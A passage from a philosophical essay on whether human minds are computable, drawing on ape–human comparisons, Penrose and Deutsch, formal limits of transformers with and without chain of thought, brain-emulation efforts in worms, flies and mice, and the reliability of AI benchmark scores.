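Neither theory supports the view that minds are uncomputable. More memory would not make a computable mind uncomputable. Penn and his co-authors compared the new process to a *physical symbol system*, Newell's name for a machine that manipulates symbols according to rules, and Dehaene's theory is also computational, since it posits mental programs. If either theory turns out to be the best explanation of how people solve these problems, it will support the explanatory reading for those abilities, but it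 won't settle whether the physics of neurons is computable.

### Following written rules

People can read an unfamiliar list of instructions and carry it out, as Turing's clerk does, and as far as anyone knows no chimpanzee can. With enough paper and patience, anyone who can follow instructions this way can imitate any Turing machine. So somewhere between apes and people, our ancestors may have crossed an important threshold in the theory of computation, from performing a limited range of tasks to being able to carry out any program. They would not have needed an uncomputable ingredient to cross it, because a Turing machine can do everything the clerk does.

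A universal Turing machine can be very simple. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described one with four states, six symbols and 22 rules. Animals can learn hundreds of words and symbols, so a patient trainer might conceivably teach a chimpanzee 22 responses to different pairs of cards, one for the state and one for the symbol. If the chimpanzee never made a mistake and never ran out of tape, it could run any program that someone else had written on the tape. Like Searle in the Chinese Room, it would not know what the program was for.

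Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, similarly thinks that even simple systems can carry out computations as sophisticated as any. But he thinks brains normally do something narrower, turning a large amount of sensory information into a few decisions. Adults can hold only about five to seven chunks of information in working memory, and he suggests this is one reason they can't run programs in their heads.

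The ability to follow rules therefore can't be all that separates people from chimpanzees. People also understand what rules are for, invent new ones and teach them to their children.

### Deutsch on DNA

In the essay the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch wrote of general intelligence that "humans have it and apes do not", and reasoned that the information for achieving it must therefore lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thought programmers might be missing just one idea, though it would have to be one of the best ever.

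The complete genomes differ more than he probably had in mind, but the amount of information in the differences is still modest. Each letter of DNA is one of four, so it carries at most two bits. Even if a quarter of the roughly 3.1 billion letters in a human genome were different, they would take up about 190 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

A contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objects that the DNA difference between chimpanzees and humans may contain only part of what intelligence requires. If intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees already have A, B and C, then the difference contains only D, and a programmer would still have to supply A, B and C. The discussion also raises the possibility that the womb or the surrounding culture contributes something essential. Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes don't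 reach the level of a human child even when people teach them directly and extensively, but a child without any culture wouldn't become a mathematician either.

Deutsch's inference also can't show that minds are computable. A diagram for building a radio fits on one page, but it doesn't contain the broadcasts. Similarly, if physics contained an oracle, a few genes might be enough to build a brain that could consult it. Deutsch rejects this possibility for a separate reason, his argument from physics. The comparison with apes adds only a rough idea of how much information might be missing.

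### Are all minds equally universal?

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that no machine could be to people what people are to insects. He says that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He concludes that people can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. The same reasoning would apply to a comparison with apes.

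His first premise is that thinking is computation, so he can't use the argument to show that minds are computable. Even if we accept the premise, the limits he sets aside are enormous. A person carrying out one step per second would need 32 years to reproduce one second of work by a computer that runs a billion steps per second. A faster computer could help, but then the person might only be reading the answer.

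The larger difficulty is that carrying out a program is not the same as understanding it. If it were, the chimpanzee with the 22 rules could think anything Deutsch can. Deutsch would deny this, because by "thinking" he means creating explanations, and he says that no ape today can even imitate unfamiliar complex behaviour by understanding what each part is for. He therefore has to show that people are universal at *explaining*, which the theory of Turing machines doesn't establish because it covers only carrying out instructions.

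On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch how all people could be universal explainers when, in one survey, more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch's account of prehistory suggests a reply. He thinks people had the mental capacity for progress for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost none, because their cultures trained children not to think of anything new. So people may fail at something they are capable of doing. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender could attribute almost any failure to upbringing.

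### Can the human step happen again?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding rejects the analogy with apes for a different reason. He thinks people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Chimpanzees have neither, so gaining them was a step from zero to one that can't be repeated. A machine might have better physics than ours, but we already have some. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, a problem people don't have with machines.

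Vinding adds that much of the step was cultural. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but had nobody to teach them. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* gives this some support. It finds that the sign sequences hunter-gatherers in central Europe made more than 40,000 years ago required about as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared some 35,000 years later.

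He also uses chess to question the idea that all human abilities lie close together on a scale that extends far above them. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating is 2882, and one estimate for perfect play is around 3600. By these figures, the best player is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But the remaining gap of 718 points still seems large, since the best player would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a perfect one, counting a draw as half a point. Perfect play also sets a ceiling in chess, and there may be no such ceiling in science or engineering.

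Vinding is right that the human advantage over chimpanzees doesn't measure what a better brain would do by itself. His suggestion that no comparable step remains is less convincing. Before language existed, no ape could have listed it among the abilities that apes lacked, and people might also lack an ability they can't yet name.

This dispute has little bearing on computability, because both sides assume that machines could do what people do. Even if human minds were uncomputable, machines might surpass people at most practical tasks, as they already have at arithmetic. Showing that human minds are computable also wouldn't show that anything much better is possible.

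### An evolutionary problem for Penrose

The comparison is more troublesome for people who think that mathematical insight is uncomputable. Proving theorems can't have helped anyone survive in the Stone Age, so these people have to explain why natural selection would have produced brains that exceed every Turing machine at it. Penrose answered in *Shadows of the Mind* that selection favoured a general ability to understand, which would have been useful for tasks such as building a mammoth trap, and that mathematical insight came with it.

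This is a good explanation of how people could have acquired a talent their ancestors never used. Deutsch gives it some indirect support, since he thinks early humans needed real understanding just to copy one another's skills. But it doesn't explain why that understanding had to be uncomputable. Trapping a mammoth involves a finite number of decisions, and natural selection can only favour what animals actually do. Penrose would have to show that uncomputable understanding was better at such tasks than a computable substitute, or at least easier for evolution to produce.

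Penrose also has to say which animals have the uncomputable ingredient. If only humans do, some new physical process must have appeared in the last six million years, and there is no sign of one in human and chimpanzee neurons or genomes. Penrose thinks that other animals are conscious too, and the microtubules in his theory occur throughout the animal and plant kingdoms, so he can say that chimpanzees also have the ingredient. But then something else, perhaps language or a larger working memory, must explain why humans can do mathematics that chimpanzees can't, and that could be entirely computable.

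Penrose could reply that mathematics requires both. But his Gödel argument is about what mathematicians can prove, and chimpanzees don't prove theorems. To show that chimpanzees share the non-computable ingredient, he would need to find something they do that no program could, and nobody has found an example.

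## What the limits of present machines show

Many people doubt that minds are computable because computers have so far been bad at many things humans do. Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. People rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one job each. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is therefore silly to learn French.

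He thought many of these limits came from a lack of memory. A machine with little storage can't behave in many different ways. Until shortly before he wrote, even a thousand digits of storage was very rare, whereas a cheap phone now stores hundreds of billions.

Turing also discussed the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers every situation, such as a traffic light that shows red and green at once. He agreed that nobody could write such "rules of conduct", but argued that laws of nature might still determine what a person does, and that failing to find those laws doesn't show there are none. As an example, he had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict a new one.

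Most limits of present machines have nothing to do with computability. A program of one design may fail at a task that other programs do easily, and engineers may lack the data, money or ideas to build a program that could exist. Some limits do apply to every Turing machine, such as the inability to solve the halting problem. Only a limit on every Turing machine could show that minds are uncomputable, and only if people don't share it.

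### Do people escape the limits of Turing machines?

Turing answered this point in 1950 too. For any machine there are questions it answers wrongly or never answers, and a person who finds one may feel superior to the machine. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that a person can outdo one machine at a time but not all of them at once.

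Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that computability theory was always narrower than cognition, and that replicating people would require a new kind of computing. One reason Kirkpatrick gives is that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside computers' logic. Goodstein's theorem, for example, says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, even though they can grow enormously first. It cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system, but mathematicians can prove it using stronger axioms. A computer can use those axioms too, so this is a limit of Peano arithmetic and not of computers.

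Kirkpatrick also points out that neurons are more complex than transistors. That affects how many transistors a simulation needs, but not whether a simulation is possible.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

The large language models behind current chatbots are mostly transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer gathers information for each token from other tokens, a process called attention, and updates that token's list. The last layer produces the next token.

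A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is. It does more computation in parallel on a longer text, but it can't carry out a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits built from simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, including gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. If a transformer's arithmetic has realistic precision, every yes-or-no problem it can solve in one pass belongs to TC⁰.

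Suppose someone lines up five different cups and swaps two at a time, and a transformer has to give the final order from a list of the swaps. The cups have only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track any number of swaps. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of problem among those that researchers believe are outside the complexity class TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length, although the problem requires far less computational power than a Turing machine has.

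Researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoided such unproved assumptions by studying chains of lookups, such as finding a woman's manager, then that manager's assistant, then that assistant's dentist. They proved that a transformer with as many layers as the chain has lookups can follow it only if the transformer's lists of numbers get much longer as the input grows. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier.

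### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer can also write down its intermediate steps, which researchers call *chain of thought*. It produces a token, adds it to the text, and makes another pass over the longer text. With the cups, it can write down the new order after each swap, so no single pass has to track more than one swap. Turing's clerk did much the same when he left himself a note at the end of each sitting.

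Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey shows how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do. The results rest on slightly different assumptions about attention and precision.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
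| Unlimited | All those a Turing machine can solve |

To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down the symbol the machine prints at each step, the direction it moves and its new state. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out from this record which symbol the machine is scanning. Suppose the machine starts on square 0, prints 1 and moves right. On square 1 it prints 0 and moves right, and on square 2 it prints 1 and moves left. The transformer adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which puts the machine back on square 1. It then looks up the last symbol the machine printed on that square, which is 0.

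Early proofs of this kind used a simplified form of attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the form that real models use. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a further proof that a single transformer of fixed size, like Turing's universal machine, can run any program if the prompt contains a suitable description of that program.

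Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed even slightly more written steps. For example, on inputs of length *n*, transformers can solve some problems with about *n*² steps that they can't solve with about *n*¹·⁹. Comparisons with Turing machines had already implied that *n*⁹ steps are more powerful than *n*. Le and colleagues showed that if *n*¹·¹ steps were no more powerful than *n*, then *n*¹·² would be no more powerful than *n*¹·¹, and so on up to *n*⁹, which contradicts the earlier result. They get from each case to the next by padding the inputs with dummy symbols.

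The limits of a single pass apply to one way of using transformers. If people can solve a problem that a transformer can't solve in one pass, the reason may be only that they took more steps, so this doesn't show that people can do something uncomputable.

### What transformers actually learn

These theorems establish that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it. Kraus and colleagues used a mathematical model of learning to study when a transformer trained on short problems will also solve longer ones. They found that, with a fixed alphabet and the usual ways of marking positions, a transformer can be guaranteed to do this only for problems in TC⁰, even if it writes down its steps.

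They also found that the transformer can get around this barrier if it has a separate label for every square of the tape and records each change of symbol instead of just the new symbol. In their experiments, similar labels and records helped transformers handle longer problems, though not perfectly.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do in one pass against the behaviour of real transformers. No theory explained all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were usually more accurate than predictions that it would be easy.

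For example, several of the theories classify checking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s as easy, but the trained transformers couldn't do this even for the strings in their training data. Three of the theories wrongly predicted that checking whether most of the symbols in a string are 1s would be hard for transformers. A real model's failure may therefore be due to its training rather than a limit on what its design can compute.

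### Simulating a worm

Brain simulation seems to test the simulation reading more directly, because it aims to reproduce what neurons do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) compares five animals. The table shows the report's figures, except for the number of human synapses, which comes from Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
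| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | not yet known |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per cubic millimetre |
| Human | about 86 billion | up to a quadrillion |

Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. According to Asterisk, they have been trying to simulate its nervous system for more than 25 years. They haven't succeeded. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, wrote in late 2025 that there was no validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons.

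The wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another. If each of the 6,200 synapses had just ten possible strengths, there would be 10⁶²⁰⁰ possible worms with the same diagram. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues activated individual neurons in living worms and recorded how others responded, covering about 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch.

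The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that the existing recordings are too small for a model of the whole worm and come from different worms. One animal's wiring may not fit another's activity. The article recommends measuring wiring, molecules and activity in the same animal, and repeating this for many animals.

A failed worm model could count against the simulation reading only if researchers had measured everything that should matter under known physics and kept their calculation errors small. If the worm still behaved differently from the model, either the known physics would be wrong or the worm would be doing something uncomputable. Nobody is close to being able to run this test, even on an animal with 300 neurons.

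### Fruit flies

Models of the fruit fly have done better, in a limited way. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from a new connectome of the adult fly's brain. Each model neuron follows much the same simple equation as the membrane in the argument from physics, and fires when it reaches a threshold. A separate machine-learning program had inferred whether each synapse excites or inhibits its target. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, when the researchers switched on the model's neurons for detecting sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are necessary for the fly to start feeding.

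It is impressive that a crude model can predict which neurons in a fly's brain take part in feeding. This suggests that for some simple reflexes, the pattern of wiring matters more than the details of each cell. But predicting everything the brain does is much harder.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of this kind to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the company had not released the part that connects the brain to the body. In a video, the virtual fly walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks.

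According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the program passes signals from the virtual world to the simulated brain every 15 milliseconds and then reads the activity of a few neurons. Two types of neuron control turning, another controls speed, and another extends the mouthparts. The fly's body has 87 joints, so something other than these few neurons has to coordinate the legs. In a real fly, the nerve cord mostly does this, but this brain model doesn't include it.

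Researchers at the Janelia research campus in Virginia and their collaborators have since published a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Within days of its release in September 2026, people had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the programs behind these videos and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the programs whose source code he could find did not demonstrate a complete loop from the senses to movement. One simulated fly appeared to hit blocks in time to music, but its programmer had trained it on a single track. It made little use of what it saw and couldn't play any other.

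### Mice, people and missing data

In 2025 the MICrONS collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. A related team trained an artificial neural network on recordings like these, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of images. The network learned from the neurons' activity, not their wiring, so its success supports something closer to the output reading than the simulation reading.

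A cubic millimetre is less than a four-hundredth of a mouse's brain, but researchers have simulated much larger networks. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that supercomputers can now simulate simplified brains on the scale of a mammal's. In late 2025 the institute and researchers in Japan presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. In 2024 a Chinese team described a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain.

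Nobody has mapped every synapse in a whole mouse or human brain, so the programmers had to fill in most of the connections from statistics and brain scans. The simulations show that computers can handle networks of this size, but not that a simulated brain would behave like a real one, let alone like a particular person's.

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main obstacle to brain emulation is data, not hardware or algorithms, and nobody has recorded any animal's entire brain at the level of single neurons. The report describes faithful models as plausible within the decade for animals with fewer than a million neurons, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Carboncopies agrees that recording activity is hard but thinks building and testing models from the data is now as big a problem as collecting it.

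Researchers also don't know how much detail a model needs. The announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* names three features that might matter: gap junctions, which connect neurons directly; glia, the brain's other main type of cell; and chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. It adds that researchers can reconstruct ever larger connectomes but are falling behind in recording the corresponding activity. None of these gaps suggests that a suitable program doesn't exist.

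### Test scores

Nobody can yet copy a brain, so most evidence about what machines can do comes from programs that don't try to. Developers usually report their progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument about complex systems rests on how hard models are to obtain, object that high scores are poor evidence of general intelligence.

One of their examples is SWE-bench, in which a program has to fix real bugs in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on one version, SWE-bench Verified. It had checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised solutions raise it.

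Landgrebe and Smith contrast this benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to keep its problems out of training data. Leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They admit that SWE-bench Pro's longer, harder problems explain part of the gap.

But the 23% score dates from the benchmark's release in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. If that estimate holds for the public part, the model must have passed some broken tasks, since it failed fewer than 20% of the tasks there. So the newer score is not very trustworthy either, but it still makes the original gap a weak argument about what machines can do.

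Landgrebe and Smith have similar doubts about other tests. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. Models that grade other models' answers tend to prefer longer ones. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

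A program that has memorised the answers to a test is also partly a lookup table, like Block's conversation machine. A high score is more interesting if the problems are new to the program, because it must then be doing something more general than looking up answers.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that use new material and resist this kind of optimisation. They cite the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which language models did well on small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A program of a few lines can solve it for any number of discs, so the models' failure can't be due to anything uncomputable in the puzzle.

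ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the kind of test they describe. Its small video games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores. According to the foundation, the best score was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

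The September figure comes from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. As with written steps, its score depended a good deal on how it could keep track of its own work.

These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, but not decisively. They can reply that developers had six months to prepare for this type of game, and that the real world is much less orderly than any game. They also say that faulty benchmarks are not evidence against the possibility of artificial general intelligence.

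When a computer succeeds at a new task, we learn that a program of practical size can do it, and that anyone who thought the task required something uncomputable was wrong. But the success concerns only that task, and doesn't by itself show whether the program works as a person does or feels anything.

We learn much less from a failure. A score of 0.50% in March 2026 did not show that exploring an unfamiliar game was beyond any computer. The computers of September could compute the same functions, if we ignore limits on time and memory, but they were running better programs. A long run of failures would be stronger evidence if engineers had plenty of data and computing power and had tried many different designs. Even then, they would still have to rule out the possibility that they had missed a suitable program.
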